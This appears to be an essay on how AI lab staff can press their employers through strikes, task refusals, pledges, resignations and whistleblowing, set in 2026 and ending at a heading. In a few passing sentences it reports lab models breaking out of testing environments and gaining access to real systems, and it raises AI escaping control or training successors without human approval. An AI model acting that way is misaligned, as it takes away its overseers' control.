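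A contract clause that lets researchers decline work doesn't guarantee that a strike over it would count as a trade dispute. Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982, and that year a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union could not turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute merely by demanding a contract term about it. A clause that people would actually use to decline work should stand a better chance than one drafted to justify a strike.

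Secret research strikes would have little protection in Britain either. Staff who take part in action the union has not called generally can't claim unfair dismissal, and an employer can refuse to pay for partial work. British law has also offered almost no protection for sympathy strikes since 1990, so staff in London could not simply stop work to support colleagues at OpenAI. Anyone adapting the seven-lab pledge would need to give each group a dispute with its own employer.

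An employer also can't lawfully dismiss an individual for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others from a danger she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal accepted that "others" could include the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A researcher could try to use this protection if she believed a model was about to escape the lab's control, but it would be much harder to use if she objected to a training run that might cause harm in two years.

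British managers can join unions and strike like anyone else, but they may be left out of the group of workers a union bargains for, which the Central Arbitration Committee sometimes has to decide. When the CWU sought recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, it asked to represent all permanent staff except managers. The committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared in June that the union was not entitled to recognition. The CWU's technology branch also failed to agree with the company that employs Wikimedia's British staff about whether to include managers, and the question went to the committee in October (Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026)). At DeepMind, senior researchers often lead teams, so excluding managers could leave the union without the right to bargain for the people Google most needs to keep.

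### Quitting, striking or refusing a task

| | Quitting | Striking | Refusing particular tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker | Salary and unvested shares, unless a new employer replaces them | Pay during the strike, and possibly the job | Usually none at first, then perhaps promotion or the job |
| Harm to the lab | Permanent loss of what the person knows | Loss of output while the strike lasts | Small, unless few others can or will do the work |
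| Reversibility | Poor | Good, unless the lab hires replacements | Very good |
| Displaced work | High if people join rivals | None while people stay on strike | None to rivals, but colleagues may take over the task |

A short strike can slow the field as much as mass resignations do over a much longer period. Suppose 200 researchers strike for three months and the lab makes up only a tenth of their output. The field loses 540 researcher-months. Suppose instead that the same 200 people quit and the lab makes up 30 percent of their output. If 60 percent of them resume capabilities research elsewhere, at 80 percent of their old productivity, the field loses 44 researcher-months each month, so the resignations would take about a year to match the strike. The strikers may make up some of the lost work afterwards, since they can keep thinking while they are out, but they will not have strengthened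 a rival.

Unlike a resignation, a strike lets managers see how well the lab runs without the strikers while there is still time to bargain with them. If AI agents and the remaining staff keep the next model on schedule, the strikers have shown that their threat to quit was weaker than people thought. They might do better to strike just before a large training run, when the lab most needs people who know what went wrong in the last one.

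Refusing a task requires the least sacrifice and is the easiest action to start alone, so it suits people willing to act when few or no others have joined. It achieves little if a colleague does the task instead, but it becomes powerful when everyone qualified to do it refuses. For some of the most difficult work, a lab may have only four or five qualified people, who could agree to refuse informally, without a website or a ballot.

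An employee who quits can no longer press for change from inside the company, but is freer to criticize it publicly. Liguori's resignation, which Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, left the union with one fewer supporter shortly before the vote. She then published DeepMind's employment contract, which includes a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend its non-disparagement clauses, and that employees think the bad publicity has made managers more cautious with the union.

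## Pledges to refuse work on weapons and dangerous technology

Scientists and engineers have often publicly pledged to refuse certain work, and some of these pledges are old enough to judge. Most required less than a mass resignation would, since a professor who turns down one grant still has a job. But the signatories faced the same problem as researchers who want a pause, because whoever wanted the work done could look for someone else to do it.

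### The Star Wars boycott

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to build a shield against nuclear missiles. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, grew into one of the largest research programs in the federal budget. In the spring of 1985 a new SDI office began recruiting academics and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries.

That summer four physicists, John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, started a pledge in response. Its signatories called the program "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text published by the American Physical Society (APS). They also argued that taking part would lend their universities' names to the program when officials wanted prestigious institutions to help win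 over Congress.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Signers included 57 percent of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to a report from that September reprinted by the optics magazine OPN. By early 1988, more than 7,000 Americans and over 12,000 people worldwide had signed, according to Science for the People, a magazine run by politically active scientists.

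Most signatories gave up only money they might have applied for. Some opponents of SDI gave up more. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had done defense research for 27 years, left a well-paid job with a contractor. Harrison Barrett quit optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it.

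Staff at government and industrial laboratories did not join the boycott as a group. They had little say over who paid for their projects, so for some, refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. They instead wrote a letter, signed by about 2,100 people, urging Congress to limit the program to exploratory research. Researchers at a frontier lab are in much the same position, so they may be less willing than the professors were to sign a refusal.

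Colleagues could have caught a professor who broke the pledge, because grants leave records. At Tufts University, the faculty arranged for a campus journal to list research projects and identify those with SDI funding. There doesn't seem to be a count of how many signatories broke the pledge.

The research continued without the signatories. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals at Cornell, where two of the pledge's founders worked. The head of the SDI office that funded universities said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. An SDI official told *Physics Today* that very little of the program was basic research, so it depended less on leading physicists than the signatories may have hoped.

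In October 1987 an SDI spokesman claimed that the boycott had made "absolutely no impact". SDI's budget seems to support this, since it more than doubled from $1.62 billion in 1985 to $3.53 billion in 1987. But the administration had asked for $5.4 billion for 1987, and Congress approved about a third less, according to figures in Physics Today's *SDI* (1987). General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, had also admitted in 1986 that his opponents' signature drive was "having a lot of impact".

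Congress had other reasons to hold back, including doubts raised in several technical studies about whether the shield could work. One congressional aide told Science for the People that support for SDI had become very thin but could not say how much the boycott had contributed. The boycott probably did more to strengthen the program's critics in Congress than to deprive SDI of researchers. A pledge by AI researchers could work in a similar way, but Congress controlled SDI's budget and does not control the money that frontier labs raise from investors and customers.

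### Biologists and mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Nobody has built a mirror cell, and some of the scientists best placed to try have decided not to. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Recipients of the grant later helped write a report warning against creating such cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working on a mirror cell until she changed direction in 2023, Common Dreams reported. In December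 2024 she and 37 other scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

This was a public commitment by the leaders of a field, not a pledge signed by thousands. It seems to have held. Scientists writing for Think Global Health believe that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, and they know of no scientist who still has mirror life as a long-term goal.

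The biologists gave up a goal they had worked toward for years, but they kept their careers. They can still build ordinary artificial cells and study mirror-image proteins, which might make good medicines. Progress in both areas could also make a mirror bacterium possible in the coming decades, so although scientists largely agree that nobody should make one, they disagree about how early in the research to stop. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (April 2026), Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that by July, preventing mirror life was proving harder than the near-consensus against it might suggest.

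The biologists' pledge not to build mirror bacteria has not faced a serious test. Nobody could have built one by now, no company stood to earn billions from one soon, and outsiders would struggle to detect a secret project. But the biologists stopped early, when they had little to lose. The closest equivalent in AI would have been an agreement on limits among the founders of the leading labs before any of them had a product to sell.

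### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and hired Google to help. Most of Google's staff learned about the contract in early 2018. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

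Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a much smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, had refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which keeps a customer's data physically separate from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for more sensitive military contracts, but managers postponed it. Google eventually built such systems, so the refusal only delayed the work.

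On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that barred Google from designing or deploying AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

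Staff got most of what they wanted partly because it cost Google very little. Executives told them the contract was worth about $9 million. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. Losing a dozen people could not have done much harm to a company with more than 80,000 employees either. Managers had more reason to worry about recruitment, morale and months of bad publicity. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in 2026 that staff had never had very direct leverage, but that they had pointed out problems and made controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

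The staff's victory ended Google's involvement in Maven but did not stop the project. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the work, and Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI on classified material, as Lovely notes.

Google's decision to drop Maven did have one lasting effect. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company as a result and feared it might back out again. A refusal can make a customer wary for years, which gives staff some influence over later contracts too.

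### Google's return to military work

Google's position changed gradually. In December 2022 the company joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Hassabis and another executive announced new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance.

Hassabis denied that he had compromised in order to keep working towards AGI. He pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and argued that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, so AI companies needed to work with governments. He also said that Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is a defensible policy, but it gives staff much less to hold the company to. An employee could once point to a weapons contract and say that Google had promised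 not to sign it, whereas managers now decide each time whether the benefits are large enough.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much money, partly because Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board, according to Lovely. Google agreed to such a board, which met once, and to a clause barring military use of DeepMind's technology. Turning down the larger offer showed that the founders were sincere in 2014, but it did not make the agreement any harder to abandon ten years later.

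In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models and drop its contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and the dispute went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused. It said the contract protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

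Nearly 1,000 employees at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI, Anthropic's two main rivals, signed a joint letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a separate petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Published accounts of these letters do not mention any threat to quit.

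In late April, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful military decisions and must help adjust its safety filters on request. SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the startup Reflection AI reached similar agreements.

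At least three people left Google over the deal. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, resigned within weeks, and Liguori followed in October.

### Why staff had less power in 2026

Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since Maven. Protest had also become riskier, because Google had fired 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

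That explanation fits ordinary staff better than AI researchers, whose job offers had never been more generous. For researchers, the bigger change was probably how much Google would lose by agreeing with them. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, but in 2026 the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from every defense contractor and was also pursuing antitrust cases against Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, speculated in 2025 that the company had dropped its weapons ban because it feared ill-treatment by the administration, though he said he had no inside information.

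The letter against classified work also drew fewer signatures than the Maven letter, 600 compared with about 4,000, even though the company had more than doubled in size. Some employees may have been afraid to sign, and others may have come to agree with Hassabis. Managers could not tell which from the number of signatures, but in either case they had less reason to expect a walkout.

### The 2018 weapons pledge and a signatory who stayed

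The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in July 2018, a few weeks after Google gave up Maven. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 5,000 people have signed, including Dean and DeepMind's three founders, and Google DeepMind signed as an organization.

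Most signatories gave up nothing by signing the pledge, because nobody had asked them to build the weapons it covered. The pledge had no definition of "support", no one to check whether signatories kept it and no penalty for breaking it.

Turner tried to use the 2018 pledge anyway. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit but might care about ten people who were hard to replace, and that Dean alone might be enough. Dean helped lead the Gemini project and had publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner reasoned that someone who had signed the pledge had in effect already agreed to leave if Google accepted an unrestricted military contract.

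Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that Dean could take to Pichai, with contract terms requiring human control over the use of force and a review body to oversee military deals. Several senior employees signaled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner met Dean for lunch in March and also sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to policy staff. Google signed the contract the next month without binding limits, and Dean stayed at the company.

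Turner has since argued publicly that a signatory in Dean's position should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that he no longer holds to it, or quit. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would probably have produced at least some binding terms. But Dean may have made a threat that failed, or pressed privately for something else.

Dean does not seem to have answered the charge in public. Lovely observed in May that Dean had condemned mass surveillance during Anthropic's dispute but stayed silent about his own company's part in enabling it. One could argue in his defense that Gemini is a general-purpose model, and that selling it to a military is not the same as helping to build an autonomous weapon. Turner answers that Google gave up its ability to restrict how the military uses the model, so a signatory who stays cannot know what he is supporting.

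The pledge is worded loosely enough that Dean could stay without clearly breaking his promise, and Turner could reasonably conclude that he had broken it. Managers have little to fear from a promise that its signatories can interpret so freely. Turner, however, gave up his job without having another and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so his work did not simply move to a rival.

### Would refusal hold at a frontier lab?

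Refusal seems to last longer and stop more of the work when few people can do that work, nobody else is ready to take it over, people refuse early, and they are clear about what they won't do. The next table applies these conditions to the main cases.

| Case | Few capable people? | No ready substitute? | Early? | Clear line? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI boycott | No | No | Yes | Yes | Research grew, but less than planned |
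| Mirror life | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes for the organism, disputed for earlier research | Work towards the organism apparently stopped |
| Project Maven | No | No | Fairly | Yes | Google left and Palantir took over |
| Google's 2026 deal | Only a few at the top | No | No | No | Google signed |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and mirror life differs from the others in many ways, most importantly in how little money there was in it. But the conditions give a rough idea of the difficulties AI researchers would face.

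A general refusal to work at frontier labs is unlikely to hold because thousands of people can do useful work there, but only a few dozen of them may be very hard to replace. More than half of the professors in the best physics departments joined the SDI boycott, and the program could manage without them because it mostly needed engineers. A pledge signed by thirty people who run a lab's training work could therefore worry its managers more than one signed by a thousand famous or sympathetic colleagues.

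The lack of a substitute is the hardest condition to meet. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon protected itself against another refusal by reaching agreements with at least eight companies, and the official in charge of its research said that it would never again rely on a single AI provider. If a lab paused, its customers and investors would similarly turn to rivals. The mirror-life biologists avoided this problem because so many of the people who might have built the organism signed the same article. AI researchers would need something like the proposed pledge across seven labs to do the same.

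It is too late for AI researchers to refuse before a product or a fortune is at stake, but they could still make promises about steps that no lab has taken. For example, they might pledge not to work at a lab that lets AI systems decide, without human approval, to train their own successors. Such a pledge would be easy to sign now because nobody would have to give anything up yet. The same was true of the 2018 weapons pledge, so signatories would need to agree in advance on which actions by a lab would oblige them to leave and on what they would lose by staying.

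A pledge can define a contract or a source of money more clearly than a purpose. A professor knows whether the Strategic Defense Initiative is paying for an experiment. In a pledge that began circulating in 1987, biologists and chemists promised not to "engage knowingly" in research that would further biological weapons. Each signatory had to decide what "knowingly" covered, and one of the pledge's organizers, Jonathan King, argued that defensive and offensive programs consisted of the same research.

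In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which had seen company records, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model that the military could use for almost anything. Unlike the drone contest, this agreement did not name a specific use that reviewers could reject.

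A pause may be easier to define than a ban on military use. If staff refused to work on training runs above a stated amount of computing power, the people who operate the lab's chips would know immediately if managers broke the limit. By contrast, no ordinary Google employee can see what Gemini does on a classified network. But a lab could stay under the limit and still make its models more capable by improving its methods. Researchers would have to decide whether to refuse that work too, and it is much harder to say where it begins.

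## Speaking up with the option to leave: resignations, pressure and dismissals

AI researchers who object to what their lab is doing rarely threaten to quit as a group. More often they press managers from inside, resign and say why in public, or take their concerns to journalists, auditors or officials. One person or a small group can do any of these. In 2026 OpenAI's staff seem to have won a concession within weeks by pressing managers. A resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, but it had much more effect on public discussion of AI than on what the labs did.

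### Pressing OpenAI over a super PAC

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It backs candidates for Congress who favor the AI industry, and it had spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law for frontier labs. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the group $25 million in 2025 and were due to give another $25 million in early 2026.

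Some of OpenAI's staff saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May 2026 they confronted Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting and pressed the company to clarify its links with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", that it had never donated to a super PAC, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. It also criticized astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

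Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused them and had no plans to give it more money. He did not announce this publicly, and it became known only at the end of September (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Staff pressure probably explains most of the June 1 statement but only part of Brockman's decision. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, credits staff in its headline. The timing fits, and Brockman was apologizing to the people who had complained. But his second donation was due by the end of March, so he was already late when staff met Lehane. Journalists had also spent that spring exposing groups tied to Leading the Future, including one that offered influencers $5,000 a video to warn about Chinese AI.

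The statement also did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, or that the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. In his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely argued that people in Washington did not believe OpenAI's denials but that some employees did. He wrote that keeping its own staff from feeling responsible for the group would be a victory for the company even if it convinced nobody else. A lab can sometimes satisfy staff who ask for a clarification without changing much.

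Some employees evidently did not think the matter was settled. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. The group later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

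OpenAI also changed its lobbying, which may matter more than a blog post. Staff had complained about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company withdrew that support and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence but does not show that the complaints caused the change.

Neither Transformer nor Stan mentions anyone threatening to leave, but managers may still have considered that staff might. Lovely believes that AI researchers have substantial leverage because they are scarce, and that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face break-in because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. This is his inference, but it fits the idea that powerful staff rarely need to make an explicit threat.

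The statement that staff demanded also cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the $25 million was Brockman's own money. Suppose the company had paid that sum itself, and managers feared losing a few researchers whose departure would cost it $500 million. On the second test, they should have given in if they thought the chance of that was above 5 percent. In the earlier example of a pause, they would have to be 75 percent sure of a walkout before giving in. Staff who can get a clarification by complaining may therefore fail if they demand a pause.

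### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. That day he published seven posts on X accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He also suggested the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, as CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reported.

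He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He also thought that people at the company were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving them up made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating the power of Anthropic's products to promote the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but the ban he suggested would probably have lowered their value.

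Other people had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who were staying publicly agreed. They included Hubinger, the alignment lead, and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Nolan reported that Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

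*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had drawn about 6 million views.

### Why Sharma got less attention

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views, but senior colleagues showed no comparable support and the company made no visible change in response. That same month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

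The two men worked for the same lab and resigned seven months apart, so comparing them suggests what else matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to public opinion, which turned against data centers around the time Sharma left. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one poll thought building them rapidly was a bad idea. People who already resented the industry were probably readier to believe it was reckless.

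The summer's incidents also gave Coxon evidence that Sharma lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. Readers who doubted in February that AI could escape its developers' control had much less reason to doubt it in September.

paddo gives more weight to the colleagues, arguing that one person's claim became a disclosure once the lab's own alignment lead had endorsed it. Some critics instead suspected coordination, because *The Wall Street Journal* published a story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. Advance notice to a newspaper is normal for someone leaving with a message, and it can't account for an audience of that size.

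These explanations are compatible, but none makes the warning more accurate. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how a claim, true or false, can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. So anyone judging the danger should give much more weight to what Hubinger and Marks wrote than to the number of views.

### What Coxon's resignation changed

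Coxon's resignation does not explain everything that happened that September. The labs had already paused some of their work after the summer's incidents, and staff had published *Pacing the Frontier*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned the day before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared, and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. The next table sorts the main events by whether the resignation could have caused them.

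| Event | Timing | Did the resignation cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labs pause some testing and training | Weeks before | No |
| Pachocki predicts a voluntary slowdown | The day before | No |
| Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligent AI | Before, and again the day after | No, but it gave him a new argument |
| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | The day after | Probably not |
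| Senior Anthropic researchers confirm much of Coxon's account | Within two days | Yes |
| Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon | Five days after | Yes |

OpenAI's call for national rules is the hardest of these to judge. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company promised to work with Congress on mandatory requirements and to keep supporting state laws in the meantime. OpenAI may have hurried the announcement because of Coxon, but a large company seldom settles a national policy overnight, and it had already suggested using that spring's state bills as a model for federal law.

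Amodei's response shows that a chief executive can agree with a critic without giving in. On September 12 he published an essay on pacing AI development that raised two of Coxon's concerns, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, which Coxon wanted governments to consider. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, since staff can now quote Amodei when they ask for more caution, but his agreement did not commit Anthropic to stopping anything.

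Politicians also responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. These were only statements, but they might matter because a law to slow AI would probably need votes from both parties, and Cruz is a Republican while Sanders sits with the Democrats.

Coxon set no conditions for staying, and Anthropic learned of his demands when he was already leaving, so it could not have kept him by agreeing to a pause. The company lost one researcher who had worked there for four months. If his resignation helps bring about a pause, it will be by persuading colleagues, voters and governments rather than by depriving Anthropic of his work.

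### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI could not count on being free to speak as Coxon did. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that they had signed. Anyone who refused, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested shares.

Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned, and she normally keeps them when she leaves. A researcher with $3 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested ones would lose $2 million by leaving quietly, but could lose all $5 million by leaving and criticizing the company. The agreements therefore did little to discourage researchers from leaving, but made it very expensive for them to criticize the company when they left.

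Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. In May 2024 Vox published the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, though Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing them. Within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of these employees from their promise not to criticize the company.

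This is one of the clearer cases of outside pressure causing a lab to change. The terms had been in use for years, and OpenAI dropped them within days of their publication. They were also indefensible once people knew about them, easy to withdraw, and likely to upset current employees, who would someday leave too. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

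Coxon benefited from the change. He still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of irresponsibility, and under the old terms that criticism could have put his shares at risk.

### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on June 4, 2024. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

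Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had just withdrawn its harshest exit terms, so these four were presumably also afraid of retaliation while they still worked there.

The letter contained few specific accusations. Kokotajlo, one of its organizers, told reporters that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, since ordinary confidentiality rules still applied. But outsiders can't tell whether a researcher is keeping quiet about something serious or has only a general worry.

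OpenAI had started to withdraw the exit agreements before the letter appeared, so the signatories can't take credit for ending them. They did propose better protections, and two of their demands, an anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation, later became law in California in a narrower form. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the law.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI and the three still disagree about why it dismissed them.

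OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave few details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

Korbak said a manager told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access to the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI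 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company investigating a security breach has good reason to restrict access to information, and an employee can break a rule while doing something useful for safety. Managers can also enforce a rule selectively against people they find troublesome. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reported that the three fired employees believed OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken. Without the investigation's findings, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation matters more.

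OpenAI had made a similar accusation before. Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, wrote a memo criticizing its cybersecurity and received no response. According to his account, which thezvi summarized, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and the company reprimanded him for it. Two disputed cases do not establish a policy, but current employees may reasonably be cautious because they have to decide whether to speak without knowing how the company will interpret its rules.

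Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand. Forlini described continuing arguments among staff, and the three wrote that some were afraid to speak. But colleagues do not seem to have walked out or publicly threatened to resign unless the company took the three back. Reinstating them would have cost the company little money, so the lack of a letter like the one for Altman in 2023 suggests that many staff were afraid, believed OpenAI's account, or did not know whom to believe.

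### What California's law protects

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A frontier lab may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

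To be protected, the employee must also report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. A post on X or a newspaper interview isn't covered. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

Coxon would probably have had no protection under SB 53 if he had published the same posts while still employed, because he worked on pretraining rather than risk assessment, addressed the public, and was worried about what the race would lead to. Korbak and Balesni probably did work that the law covers, but METR is a private organization and not one of the law's listed recipients. They would have a stronger case if they had also reported a serious danger to a manager who could investigate it.

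If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard should make managers more careful about firing someone who has just used the internal channel. But a court case can take years, and the lab may release its next model within months.

The law does not cover a threat to resign over a general fear of AI, but staff who want a pause could still use it to report a specific danger to officials with the power to act. If they did so before making any joint threat, managers might find it harder to dismiss their demand for a pause as speculation.

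### Did the option to leave strengthen voice?

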